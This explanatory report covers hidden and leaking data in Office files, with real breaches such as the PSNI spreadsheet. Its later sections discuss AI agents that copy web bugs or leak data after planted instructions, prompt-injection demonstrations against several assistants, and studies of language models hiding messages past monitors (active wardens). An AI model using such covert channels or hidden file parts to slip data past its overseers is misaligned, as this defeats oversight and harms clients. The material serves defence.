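| Link to another workbook | On updating the link, often when the file opens | Time, network address, name of the requested file | A question about updating, unless someone has already trusted the file |
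| Linked object, such as a chart from another file | On updating the object | Time, network address, name of the requested file | The last stored picture of the object, often with a question about updating |
| Word field that inserts outside content | On updating the field | Time, network address, name of the requested file | The inserted content, but not the field's code |
| Remote template | On opening the document | Time, network address, sometimes login details | An ordinary document, or a login box |

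### Linked pictures

Since Word 97, an author adding a picture from the internet to a document has been able to either copy it into the file or store only its address, which keeps the file small. *Microsoft Word Documents that "Phone Home"* (Smith, 2000) pointed out that Word had to fetch a picture stored this second way every time somebody opened the document, so whoever ran the web server could see each opening. The picture could be a single invisible pixel. Advertisers already used such pictures, called "web bugs", on web pages and in emails.

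Smith, the chief technology officer of a research group called the Privacy Foundation, said the server received the picture's full address and the network address and host name of the reader's computer. In an office, the host name typically included the company's name. The server could also get a cookie, a small identifier that a website stores in a browser, because Word used Internet Explorer to fetch pictures. With a cookie, the document's author could match a reader to a visitor to the author's website. Most readers would not have known about any of this.

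Most of the uses Smith described were for a document's owner, not a thief. A company could put a different serial number in the picture's address in each copy of a confidential document. If a request for the picture then came from outside the company's network, the company could tell from its log which copy had leaked and often which organisation had it. An author could also put a separate bug in every paragraph, and anyone who pasted a paragraph into another document would probably copy its bug too. An agent that assembles a client report from a supplier's documents could copy a bug in the same way, and the supplier would learn when and where the client read the report.

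This was a demonstration with sample files for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Smith found no evidence that anyone was using web bugs in Word documents. Microsoft said the same, but confirmed that Word fetched the pictures. The Privacy Foundation considered linked pictures useful and did not want Microsoft to remove them, but asked for cookies to be off by default outside the browser.

Office later began to block such content. Microsoft's *Plan external content settings in the 2007 Office system* describes links to outside pictures, media and data as disabled by default, with a bar at the top of the document that tells the user and lets them enable the links. On its current help page, Microsoft says that Office blocks external content by default "in workbooks and presentations", which leaves out Word documents. A company therefore can't rely on Office to warn a client who opens a Word report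 with a linked logo.

### Links to other workbooks and linked objects

When a formula in one workbook refers to a cell in another, Excel stores the other file's location and the last values it fetched. It can update those values when someone opens the workbook with the formula. If the other file is on an outside server, the server's owner can change the figures that the next reader sees.

In most offices the source is on an internal drive. Suppose the freight company's agent builds the client report with a link to the internal workbook that contains the rates. The furniture maker's computer can't reach that workbook, so no request gets through. But the report still contains the fetched values and the source's location, which often includes the name of a server, a project or another client.

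An intruder can also use links between workbooks to find other workbooks to search. The script in the ChatGPT for Google Sheets demonstration used them this way, but the links themselves sent no data out.

Organisations can forbid Excel to open certain risky or outdated file types, but a workbook could still pull in data from a forbidden file through a link. Microsoft's *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* describes a change that would disable such links. An existing link would keep its last value and appear as failed in a list of links, and a new one would show an error in the cell. The change was due in autumn 2025, but Microsoft put it on hold on 25 November. Even when it takes effect, it will cover only the forbidden file types, so a link to an ordinary .xlsx file on an unknown server will still work.

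A linked object is a piece of another program's file that appears inside a document, such as an Excel chart on a slide. The deck stores a picture of the chart and the location of the workbook it came from. Embedding the object instead of linking it avoids storing that location. This works well for a logo, but an embedded chart may bring its whole workbook into the deck. A plain picture of the chart includes neither the location nor the workbook, although the client can no longer update it.

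### Fields that fetch other files

A field is a placeholder in a Word document that Word fills in, such as a date or a page number. Some fields insert material from another file. A law firm might use one to put its standard disclaimer into every letter.

In security bulletin MS02-059, Microsoft (2002) described how an attacker could use such a field to steal a file:

1. The attacker prepares a document with a field that refers to a file on the victim's computer, and sends it to the victim.
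2. The victim opens the document. The field updates without any sign, and the document now includes the contents of the victim's file.
3. The victim sends the document back, for example after editing it.

The stolen text was carried out in a file that the victim chose to send. In one special case, the document could instead post data directly to a website, but only the first line of the targeted file. Excel 2002 had a similar flaw in the links that update one workbook from another. The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, republishes, names the Word fields that insert text and pictures.

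Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate, partly because the attacker had to know the exact name and location of the file, and a wrong guess left an error message in the document. The attacker could obscure the stolen text but not hide it permanently, since Word can display all its field codes, and Microsoft argued that this left a clear trail for the police. The need to know the location was a real obstacle, but the trail is less reassuring, because a victim who suspects nothing has no reason to display the field codes before sending the document back. The bulletin explains how an attack would work but does not report one.

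Microsoft's first public statement on the problem recommended Word 2002 "for best security", but the later bulletin listed that version as affected. Microsoft also blamed customers' confusion on people who had published the flaw instead of reporting it privately. The patch stopped Word from updating fields with outside content unless the user triggered the update, and made Excel prompt for permission in the one situation where it had not.

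The patch fixed the field but did not address the wider pattern, in which a document comes in, picks up confidential material and goes back to its sender. Agents can repeat that pattern without any flaw in Word. If the furniture maker sends the freight company a supplier questionnaire, and an agent with access to the whole contracts folder fills it in, the answers may contain more than the questions require, and the furniture maker will receive the extra information when the questionnaire is returned.

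### Remote templates and login details

A Word document gets its styles and layout from a template. If the template is at a web address, Word fetches it when it loads the document. *Template Injection* (2018) describes two ways attackers misuse this. It is entry T1221 in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

In one type of attack, Word fetches a remote template that contains malicious code. The emailed document itself contains no macro or script, so a scanner that examines only that file finds nothing unusual. MITRE lists many real cases, including attacks by APT28 and Gamaredon and the Lazarus Group's Operation Dream Job campaign. Some attackers use the same method in RTF, an older text format that Word also opens.

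A remote template can also leak login details. The template's address points to a server that asks for a login, and the reader's computer tries to log in. MITRE calls this forced authentication. With a web server, the reader may see a login box and type in a password, thinking that Word needs it. With a Windows file server, the computer may automatically send a value derived from the user's password. The groups DarkHydrus and Dragonfly used this method in documents they sent to victims. MITRE warns that switching off macros, the usual advice against malicious Office files, may not stop a forced login.

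Gamaredon also adds remote templates to documents already on the computers it has broken into, so a file that an employee wrote can contain one. If an agent later bases a new report on that file, it may copy the reference to the template too, even though nobody has given the agent a malicious instruction.

### A test of both formats

Müller, Ising and colleagues (2020), in *Office Document Security and Privacy*, looked for all such features systematically. They searched for legitimate functions that an attacker could misuse, as opposed to programming errors, in OOXML and in OpenDocument. The specifications run to about 6,500 and 800 pages. The team then tested Microsoft Office and LibreOffice on attacks in which a victim opens a malicious document, and found both programs vulnerable in all five classes:

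- **Denial of service.** A small archive expands to as much as a thousand times its size and overloads the computer.
- **Invasion of privacy.** The file contacts a server when someone opens it, or contains needless metadata.
- **Information disclosure.** The file sends out values that the user types into a spreadsheet, includes files from the user's disk, or obtains the value that Windows derives from the user's password.
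- **Data manipulation.** The file writes to other files on the computer, or shows different content in different programs.
- **Code execution.** The file runs the attacker's code, for instance through a macro.

The attacks did not necessarily all work in both programs. For example, the method for overwriting files used a type of form that belongs to OpenDocument, and the fix was in LibreOffice.

Müller and colleagues also estimated that a modern graphics card would need two and a half hours to recover an eight-character password from the newer form of the value that Windows sends in a forced login. They considered the older forms already broken. Depending on a company's Windows settings, an attacker may also be able to log in with the value without recovering the password. This may be the most serious of the leaks through external references, because a password can give access to far more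 than one report.

LibreOffice made two changes in version 6.4.4 after reports from Müller. One fixed a flaw in "stealth mode", an optional setting that lets only trusted documents fetch outside content. LibreOffice's *CVE-2020-12802 remote graphics contained in docx format retrieved in 'stealth mode'* (2020) reports that the mode had not blocked linked pictures in .docx files. The fix helps only people who switch the mode on, whereas Müller and colleagues recommended privacy by default.

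The other change concerned forms, which could previously send their contents anywhere, including to a file on the user's disk. The researchers had used this to overwrite LibreOffice's settings and run code after a single click. According to LibreOffice's *CVE-2020-12803*, forms can now send data only to web addresses. That prevents the overwriting, but a form can still send what the user enters to an outside server.

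Müller and colleagues also wanted the standards to be less ambiguous, so that one file could not display different content in Microsoft Office and LibreOffice. This matters more now that agents handle files, because if an agent checks a finished report in LibreOffice and the client opens it in Word, the check may not cover what the client sees. When an agent reads a file, the content it receives can also differ from what a person sees. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) presents 21 constructions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and traces what different extraction tools and AI interfaces pass on to a language model.

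### Which routes have involved an agent?

The file-based *ReLeak* attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot publicly demonstrated an attack on an agent that used a link in a saved file, though the link may have been an ordinary hyperlink rather than a linked picture. The attacks on Claude for Excel and Ramp did load a picture, but through a formula.

Neither these demonstrations nor the one against ChatGPT for Google Sheets sent data out through a link to another workbook, a linked object, a Word field or a remote template. This is weak evidence that agents are safe from those routes, because the researchers needed only one way to send data out in each attack, and pictures, scripts and ordinary links were enough. MITRE's real cases show that remote templates work against human readers, but its entry does not mention AI, so the cases are not evidence about files that agents make.

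### References that nobody meant to add

An agent may also add an external reference innocently. When a user asks for a report with the company logo and gives the logo's web address, the agent can either download the picture and embed it or write the address into the file. A sandbox without network access protects the agent's session but prevents the download, so it could make a linked logo more likely. The client's computer then loads the logo from that address.

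Copying and converting can have the same effect. In Excel, copying a sheet into a new workbook can turn references to sheets that weren't copied into links to the old file. Pictures pasted with text from a web page may stay linked. The web bug report began when Smith followed up a tip from Barry Shell, a research communications editor at a Canadian university, that Word went online when he pasted web text into a document.

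An innocent reference usually leaks little beyond the time the file was opened, the reader's network address and perhaps the name of an internal server. A reviewer can get some idea of whether a reference is innocent from the address it points to. A short address on the company's own website is probably a logo, while a long one on an unfamiliar server, with numbers or unexplained characters at the end, is a reason to look at what the agent read before it wrote the file. But a short address doesn't prove that a reference is innocent, because a serial number of a few digits is enough to identify which copy someone opened.

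## What can a file carry that its reader does not see?

Most hidden data in Office files comes from useful features. Excel keeps the rows behind a pivot table so that a reader can rearrange the summary. Word keeps deleted sentences while tracking changes so that a co-author can restore them, and PowerPoint keeps the cropped-off part of a photograph in case the author wants it back. The data becomes a problem when the sender has forgotten about it or never knew it was there.

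### Workbooks

Workbooks have the most places for hidden data and can hold the most of it. Most of the places below appear in *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden* (2025), a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

| Carried data | How it gets there | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rows, columns and sheets | Someone hides source data or working figures instead of deleting them | Unhide them in Excel, or read the list of sheets in the archive |
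| Sheets out of view | The workbook has more tabs than fit on the screen | Scroll through the tabs, or count the sheets |
| Filtered rows | Someone filters a list and saves the workbook | Clear every filter |
| Distant or invisible cells | Someone moves figures far away from the visible table, or gives text the colour of its background | Go to the last used cell, or convert every sheet to plain text |
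| Stored pivot rows | Excel saves a copy of the source data with the pivot table | Double-click a total, or look for cache parts in the archive |
| Saved values from linked files | Excel saves the last values it fetched | List the workbook's links |
| Data model | Someone imports tables from databases or other files to analyse them together | Open Excel's data model window |
| Connection details | Excel saves where imported data came from | List the workbook's queries and connections |

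Stored pivot rows are easy to miss because, as the ICO warns, they can stay with a pivot table after someone copies it to a new workbook or deletes the source worksheet. If the freight company's agent had deleted the hidden client list but kept the pivot table, the furniture maker could still have read every client's shipments. Some of Excel's advanced filter controls also save a copy of their data.

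Saved values from linked files behave in much the same way, and stay in the workbook even if someone deletes the source file.

A database connection saved in an office file can be a worse leak than the data it fetched. Forrester and Irwin's *An Investigation into Unintentional Information Leakage through Electronic Publication* lists database locations, user names and passwords among the information that office files may store. A recipient might be able to use these to query the database directly, if it is reachable from outside.

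Excel can hide a sheet in two ways. A sheet hidden the ordinary way still appears in the Unhide menu. A macro or program can also hide a sheet from that menu, so a careful person who looks there will conclude that the workbook has no hidden sheets. The main part of the archive lists the sheet in both cases.

People also misunderstand passwords. Many only stop someone from editing a sheet, and the ICO points out that only a strong password on the whole file prevents someone from opening it.

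Excel's checking tool, Document Inspector, finds many of these things, but according to the ICO it cannot detect data that someone has moved to remote rows or columns. The regulator also suggests checking whether the file is larger than its visible content would explain. This check is crude but takes seconds. Another suggestion is to convert the workbook to a simpler format, such as CSV, to expose what is in it. However, Excel normally saves only one sheet at a time as CSV, so a reviewer who converts just the visible sheet will not see what the others contain.

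### Slide decks

Speaker notes are the most familiar data that a slide deck carries without showing its audience. They appear below the slide during editing but not during the presentation. Forrester and Irwin observe that the notes usually contain the speaker's private thoughts about the slide. This is harmless in a meeting, but a client who later asks for "the slides" may receive the notes too. PowerPoint's notes view shows them all.

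A deck can also have hidden slides, or text boxes beyond the slide's edge or under a picture. Cropping a picture normally changes only which part PowerPoint displays. If an employee crops a screenshot of the accounts to one line, the recipient can drag the edges back out or open the full picture from the archive.

Charts can carry the most hidden data. A PowerPoint chart usually includes a small workbook so that its author can change the numbers. When someone copies a chart from Excel and chooses to embed it, PowerPoint may store the entire source workbook, including sheets unrelated to the chart. The recipient can open that workbook with the command for editing the chart's data. Even a workbook that holds only the chart's numbers can reveal more than the slide, which may show rounded percentages when the workbook has the exact revenue.

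UK Government Security's *How to publish information safely quick guide* tells officials to check charts for linked data. Kaspersky's *How ephemeral metadata may cause real problems*, from a company that sells security software, uses a document from a US government website to illustrate the problem of files embedded in other files. An OOXML archive normally keeps embedded files in a separate folder, where they are easy to list. Each one is a complete office file with its own hidden sheets and author field, so anyone inspecting the outer file has to open each embedded file and repeat the inspection.

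### Text documents and PDFs

When Word tracks changes, a deleted sentence stays in the document's main part, marked with the time and the name of the person who deleted it. Word can show the document as if all the changes were final, and an author working in that view may believe the old text is gone. Comments also record names and times. A reviewer can see the deleted text and the comments by switching Word to show all markup.

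Lawyers have revealed this kind of history by accident. When the software company SCO sued DaimlerChrysler, according to Forrester and Irwin, data in the Word file showed that the complaint had originally been against Bank of America.

Authors can also format text as hidden, which keeps it off the page until someone turns on the setting that displays hidden characters. White text on a white background is a cruder method. It stays invisible even with that setting on, but a program that extracts the document's text will normally find it.

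PDFs have fewer of these features, but covering something up in a PDF often fails. The *Washington Post* once published a scanned letter with black boxes over an address and a telephone number, and a reader could remove the boxes because they were separate from the scan. In other PDFs, the reader can copy the text from under the box.

Anyone who can edit a Google Doc can also open its earlier versions and read paragraphs that the author removed before sharing the link.

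### Metadata, custom properties and image descriptions

Every kind of office file can contain metadata. In OOXML, one part typically records the author, the last person who saved the file and the file's dates. Another records the program used and may include the company, the manager and the template. A template named after another client would reveal that client's name to the recipient. Forrester and Irwin also found that older Office files could contain the document's full path on a computer or server.

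Small details in a file's metadata can embarrass an organisation or help an intruder. Metadata in a UK government document on Iraq revealed the names of four employees who had worked on it and where they had stored it. An attacker who collects many files from one organisation's website can learn its user names, server names and software versions.

Organisations and their software add custom properties, such as a case number from a filing system or a confidentiality label. The first screen of a program's file information may not show these, so listing them from the archive is safer.

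Image descriptions tell people who use screen readers what a picture shows. They can name a person whom the author has since cropped out, or describe an older version of a chart. A reviewer should correct them rather than delete them all, because some readers depend on them. A photograph in the file may also have its own metadata, including where it was taken.

*Disclosing Private Information from Metadata, hidden info and lost data* (Alonso and Rando, 2009) reported that OpenOffice left a document's metadata unencrypted even if the document had a password.

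### How much did people leave in published files?

In a study published in 2004, Simon Byers, a researcher at AT&T, tried to measure hidden text in Word documents. *Online document search reveals secrets* (Knight, 2003) describes his method. Byers typed random keywords into an ordinary search engine and collected more than 100,000 Word documents. He converted them to plain text with two free programs, then used a short script to pick out the text that Word did not display.

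According to Forrester and Irwin, nearly half of the documents had between 10 and 50 hidden words, a third had between 50 and 500, and a tenth had more than 500. Byers found people's names, email headers, network paths, deleted text and passages from related documents.

The lowest group is probably not very alarming, since an author's name and a file path can account for ten words. But a tenth of the sample, around 10,000 documents, had more than 500 hidden words, which is about a page of text. People had put these files on the web for anyone to read. Files that companies send privately to clients may contain more hidden text.

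Byers's percentages don't apply to today's documents. Word then used the older .doc format and had a "fast save" option, which added changes to the end of the file instead of rewriting it, so deleted text could survive by accident. Microsoft's *Protecting Personal Data in Your Word 2003 Documents* also describes a feature that stored earlier versions as hidden text in the same file. Microsoft later dropped both features. In a .docx file, deleted text normally survives only if change tracking was on. Workbooks haven't improved in this way, because pivot tables and hidden sheets still work much as they did.

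### The Northern Ireland police spreadsheet

On 3 August 2023, somebody asked the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) how many officers and staff it had at each rank or grade. The request was made under freedom of information law, through a public website that also publishes the answers. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2024) reconstructs what happened next:

1. An employee downloaded data on the whole workforce into a workbook and used further sheets to work out the figures.
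2. The employee deleted all the tabs on the screen except the one with the finished table. The original data was on a sheet whose tab was out of view. Three small dots beside the remaining tab were the only sign of it.
3. The head of the team opened the workbook and checked that the table was accurate and answered the question.
4. The official handling the request tried to copy the table into a Word letter. The copying failed, so the official decided to attach the workbook.
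5. The communications department looked at the workbook and approved it.
6. The official uploaded it at 14:31 on 8 August.

The remaining sheet listed all 9,483 officers and staff, with surnames, initials, roles and places of work. Police officers noticed it after about an hour and a half, and the website hid the file two hours and twenty minutes after it was published. Six days later, the PSNI said it was confident that dissident republicans, who have attacked police officers, had the list. By the end of the month, almost 4,000 people had referred themselves to the unit that the PSNI set up to assess threats against its staff.

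The ICO fined the PSNI £750,000, reduced from a calculated £5.6 million under a policy of limiting fines on public bodies. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025) cites a senior PSNI officer's estimate of £174 million to £217 million for the cost of recovery and future lawsuits.

ICO's *PSNI facing a £750k fine following spreadsheet error* (2024), which first announced the proposed fine, referred to a "hidden" tab, but the later notice makes clear that nobody had hidden the sheet. A script that searches the archive for sheets marked as hidden would therefore have found none and passed the workbook, while a script that lists all the sheets would have reported two where the sender expected one.

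Three groups checked the file after its creator did, and all missed the extra sheet. The PSNI said its staff had followed the procedure. The ICO found that the procedure contained nothing about Excel or checking for hidden data, though one of its checklists covered spelling and the correct citation of legal exemptions. More reviewers would probably not have helped, because they would have checked the same table.

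### The Afghan applicants spreadsheet

Six days after the PSNI published its workbook, the UK Ministry of Defence discovered a breach that had begun eighteen months earlier. On 22 February 2022, an official had emailed a trusted contact outside the ministry a spreadsheet about Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. The file appeared to cover about 150 applicants, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) reports that it actually held 33,345 lines of data on 18,700 applicants and, in some cases, their families.

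The ministry found out on 14 August 2023, when somebody posted the details of ten of these people on Facebook. It feared that the Taliban would use the list to find people who had worked with British forces. A court order, whose existence was also secret, kept the breach secret until 15 July 2025. Meanwhile the government secretly set up a resettlement scheme. The ministry estimates that the scheme will bring 7,355 people to the UK because of the breach and cost around £850 million, excluding any compensation.

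The government expected to spend that sum in response to a risk, and the harm the file actually did is much less certain. An independent review in 2025 concluded that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, and that the data might not have spread as far as officials had feared.

Public accounts disagree about where the extra data was. The BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* mentions a hidden tab, and Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* mentions hidden rows. The National Audit Office says only that the data was not evident to the sender. The BBC also reports that the ministry had warned staff about hidden tabs before the leak, but the warning did not prevent it.

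The regulator did not fine the ministry for this breach. It called the incident unacceptable but accepted that the official had needed to share some data urgently (ICO, 2025). A year later, Members of Parliament were more critical. Their report blamed "a foreseeable systemic failure" and not just one person's mistake (Markson, 2026).

Other public bodies had made similar mistakes. Norfolk and Suffolk police answered requests for crime statistics in 2021 and 2022 with files that contained hidden data on 1,230 people, including victims of sexual abuse. The Cabinet Office named hidden data in spreadsheets as one of three themes in the incidents it reviewed. It chose those incidents because they were serious and well known, so they do not show how often ordinary spreadsheets expose hidden data.

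### What is different when an agent writes the file?

People made all of these files. Few instances from agent-made files have been documented, far too few to calculate percentages like Byers's. An agent might naturally copy source data into a helper sheet and leave it there, or put part of its prompt into a deck's speaker notes, but there is little public evidence of how often either happens.

The file libraries that agents use are easier to assess, because anyone can read their code. Four common ones for the programming language Python record the following unless the agent's program sets something else:

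| Library | File type | Default metadata |
|---|---|---|
| openpyxl | Excel | The library's name as author |
| XlsxWriter | Excel | No author; Microsoft Excel as the program |
| python-docx | Word | The library's name as author, and a remark that it generated the file |
| python-pptx | PowerPoint | The name of the library's developer as author |

These defaults reveal which tool made the file and almost nothing about the company, but they can mislead an investigator. The two libraries for Word and PowerPoint each start from a built-in template with a 2013 creation date, so a new deck made by an agent may appear to be more than a decade old and the work of a stranger. XlsxWriter's entry could suggest that a person made the workbook in Excel.

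Picture names are more likely to leak information. When a program inserts a picture from a file, python-pptx stores the file's name as the image description, and python-docx stores it as the picture's name. If the freight company's agent draws a chart, saves it under a name that mentions another client's margin, and puts it on a slide, the furniture maker receives that name with the slide, and software that reads slides aloud would speak it.

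Editing an existing workbook carries the larger risk. When openpyxl opens and resaves a workbook, it keeps the original author. By default, it also keeps pivot tables with their stored rows and the saved values from linked workbooks. It loses some other content, such as drawn shapes. An agent that checks its work by looking at visible cells has little reason to notice what was kept or lost.

Agents also leave some records by design. Claude for Excel has an option to log its actions in a sheet of the workbook, and a company that sends out the workbook may send the log too. The log can help explain a leak, so the company has to keep a copy for itself and remove the sheet from the version it sends to the client.

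An agent may be safer than the PSNI's employee in one respect. It usually gets the list of sheets from code, which includes every sheet, even those whose tabs don't fit on the screen. If told to keep only the finished table, it would be unlikely to miss a sheet whose tab was hidden behind three small dots, though it could still leave the pivot rows in the file.

The Afghan case is closer to the normal situation with agents, because the official sent a file without knowing what was in it. In regular reports, data that someone removes from one version can also return in the next, as happened in a breach at the Cabinet Office in 2019. A new computer system included some postal addresses in the list of people receiving honours. Staff edited the file instead of correcting the system, so the addresses reappeared in every new version. The Cabinet Office published them, and the regulator fined it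 £500,000 but agreed to reduce this to £50,000 after an appeal. An agent that rebuilds a monthly report from the same script could likewise restore data that a person had removed.

### Accident and intent

Someone who wants to take data out can also use any place in this catalogue. Forrester and Irwin imagined an employee who stores a confidential document as an earlier version of what looks like a family letter and then emails the letter. An agent following planted instructions could use a hidden sheet or a custom property the same way, as long as the attacker receives the file.

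Attackers also use these places to hide data in incoming files. In PromptArmor's demonstrations, for example, the hidden data was planted instructions, written in text the same colour as its background. A company can therefore use the same inspection on the files it sends and the files it gives its agents.

The inspection works best if it reports everything it finds in these places. A search for clients' names would catch a forgotten client list, but someone acting deliberately could abbreviate or scramble the names. It would be harder to disguise the presence of a second sheet in a report that shows only one, or of several thousand characters in a custom property.

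Liu and Tsai (2007), in *A New Steganographic Method for Data Hiding in Microsoft Word Documents*, hid messages in tracked changes that looked like ordinary collaboration between two authors. A reviewer would probably not recognise the message, but would see that the document had tracked changes. A company that blocks outgoing documents with tracked changes would therefore stop the message without knowing it was there.

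## Can a model hide a message in ordinary-looking content?

A company can block outgoing documents that contain tracked changes, but a message can also be hidden in the text itself, which the company can't ban. Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent content so that nobody suspects it is there, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists.

Language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking content to a limited extent when someone tells them how. There appears to be no public case of a model doing this in an office file on its own initiative.

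### The prisoners' problem

The standard example comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who posed it in 1983 and published it as *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter they exchange. If he finds a coded message, he puts them in solitary confinement. Their letters therefore have to look ordinary to him but contain the plan for a reader who knows how to find it. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) assumes that the warden knows the general technique, so the prisoners' safety depends on a secret key they share.

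The story was a way to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The US and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report how many missiles were there, but not where they were. Each country had to make sure the other's sensors couldn't hide the missiles' locations in their permitted reports.

Some messages include extra bits that prove who sent them. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that a sender can use some of these bits for a hidden message without changing the open one, but this weakens the proof of origin by the same number of bits.

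In the freight company's case, the agent is the prisoner who writes the letters, the account manager is the warden, and the second prisoner is anyone who receives the report and knows how to read the hidden part. Steganography is harder to use than a hidden sheet containing a client list, which any recipient can read, because the recipient must know how the data was hidden. An attacker who plants instructions for the agent could include a rule for hiding the data, but an investigator who found those instructions would know where to look.

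### Why visible content is harder to clean

A cleaning tool can delete the author field because nobody at the furniture maker needs it. But the client needs the report's sentences, which must have some wording, order and layout, so a tool can only replace those with another version that is just as good.

Visible content also lacks the archive labels that reveal a hidden sheet or stored pivot rows. A sentence an agent chose in order to pass on data can look exactly like one it chose for style. According to Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks*, Document Inspector can't even detect white text on a white background, and it doesn't try to judge whether visible wording has a second purpose.

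Anderson and Petitcolas report that in the 1980s Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks of cabinet documents, apparently had the government's word processors programmed to encode the user's identity in the spacing between words, so that a leaked document could be traced to the minister responsible.

Most academic work on hiding data in OOXML files concerns the archive rather than the visible content. *Data concealment and detection in Microsoft Office 2007 files* (2009) showed that someone can hide data in custom parts and relationships, and that an investigator can find it by looking for ones that don't belong. *Data hiding and detection in Office Open XML (OOXML) documents* presented a method for searching all the XML files in an archive, which was faster and more complete than the traditional search.

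In *New Steganographic Techniques for the OOXML File Format* (2011), Castiglione, D'Alessio and colleagues presented further methods and compared them with Microsoft's cleaning tool. A longer version, *Hiding information into OOXML documents* (2011), looked at about 50,000 Office files and concluded that the methods would be useful in practice. Stojanov, Mileva and colleagues say in *MSWordSST* that all four of the 2011 methods resist Document Inspector.

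Stojanov and colleagues built their own detector for nine other methods, most of which change the formatting of a Word document too slightly for a reader to notice. On an ordinary computer, the detector took about a minute to check a one-page document and over 18 minutes to check ten pages. They thought a better implementation would be faster. The detector is also limited because each test looks for one known method, and it did not cover the four from 2011.

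A company should worry less about these methods than about a message hidden in the wording, because rebuilding the file from its visible content removes much of the data they hide.

### How much data fits?

The number of free choices in a document limits how much it can hide. Suppose an agent makes *k* independent choices, each among *m* options that the reader would find equally acceptable. There are *m*<sup>*k*</sup> possible versions of the document, and picking one of them can convey at most

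*k* × log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) bits.

A report with 300 choices between two options can carry at most 300 bits, or slightly under 38 bytes. This is enough for a short password or a 256-bit encryption key, but far too little for a customer list. If a client's name and rate take 30 bytes of plain text, the report has room for one client, and a list of 1,000 clients would need 800 such reports.

Giving each choice four options instead of two only doubles the limit, to 600 bits. In a real report, many choices aren't free, because the figures have to be right and the sentences have to agree with them. Anderson and Petitcolas warn that such calculations give only an upper bound. The amount someone could hide without a capable warden noticing may be much less.

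Free prose can hide far more data than 300 two-way choices can, because a writer has many acceptable options at almost every word. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) hid whole passages inside unrelated ones of equal length. An open model small enough to run on a laptop did this in seconds. In principle, a one-page letter could hide another one-page letter.

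However, this demonstration relied on special software with access to the probabilities that the model calculates for each word, and the recipient needs the same model and a secret key. An agent that simply writes a report isn't working this way. The method also worked poorly when the hidden text was hard for the model to predict. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random-looking string of 32 characters, the cover text was nonsense, so the method is better suited to hiding prose than keys.

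Researchers have put more work into hiding messages than into finding them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them. Older methods edit an existing text and can hide little, because too many edits would be noticed. Methods that generate a new text avoid that limit. Detectors based on large language models appeared only recently, and Yan and colleagues consider them underexplored. The hiding methods also have practical problems. For example, the recipient's software may split the text into different units from the sender's, which garbles the message.

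### The active warden

A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe postal censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

An active warden can damage a hidden message without finding it, by preserving what the reader needs and changing everything else. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) call the guiding idea "minimal requisite fidelity", meaning the level of accuracy that users still find acceptable but that destroys hidden communication.

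Fisk and colleagues applied this to network traffic, where written rules define what each field means. A warden can therefore change whatever the rules leave unspecified and be confident that this completely eliminates certain hidden channels. Pictures have no such rules, so a warden can only add noise up to the point where people would notice it.

An Office file contains an archive that follows a published standard and visible text that has to satisfy a human reader. A company can easily take some visible choices away from an agent by sorting the rows by a fixed rule, applying its own template, and rounding figures to the precision the client needs. Prose is harder to control. A second model could reword the whole report, but someone would have to check that it hadn't changed the meaning of a contract term or a forecast.

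*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes an active warden for the messages that AI agents send. The software standardises the text and can have a model rephrase it. It also tracks how much suspected hidden data goes to each destination, and delays or blocks messages when the total reaches a limit. Metere aims to make the channel too slow to be useful, but doesn't claim to stop every leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending or withholding a message.

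Metere tested his own defence software against 15 ways of hiding data in text, pictures and sound. Recipients could recover nothing from the channels the software could destroy. It could only limit one picture channel, because destroying that one would have ruined the image. The result is encouraging, but Metere, who works for the firm Enclawed, chose the attacks himself, and an attacker may find a method he didn't test.

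A secret key makes the warden's job harder because he can't tell which details matter and has to make changes at random. When there is no key, longer documents favor the warden. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) showed that the number of errors needed to derail a message without a key grows no faster than the square root of the document's length. If a document becomes 100 times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so spreading a message thinly over a long report makes it more fragile.

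### What models can do when asked

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash ordinary writing tasks, along with a short secret message and a rule for hiding it. None of the three was its maker's most capable model. The models produced 7,200 texts, and each then tried to recover the messages from its own texts.

The results varied widely between models and between rules. Many failures had simple causes. Under one rule, for example, 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 texts were too short to hold the message, compared with 28 of Gemini's. The models' ability to read the messages also varied widely. When all three received the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one.

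The most worrying result for anyone checking files is that 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini, contained the message in a form that the instructions had not spelled out. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the same checks found nothing in 1,500 texts that Tailor and colleagues paired with unrelated messages. In another 168 cases, a program could reconstruct a message that the model reading the text had missed, so failing to find a message doesn't prove that a text contains none.

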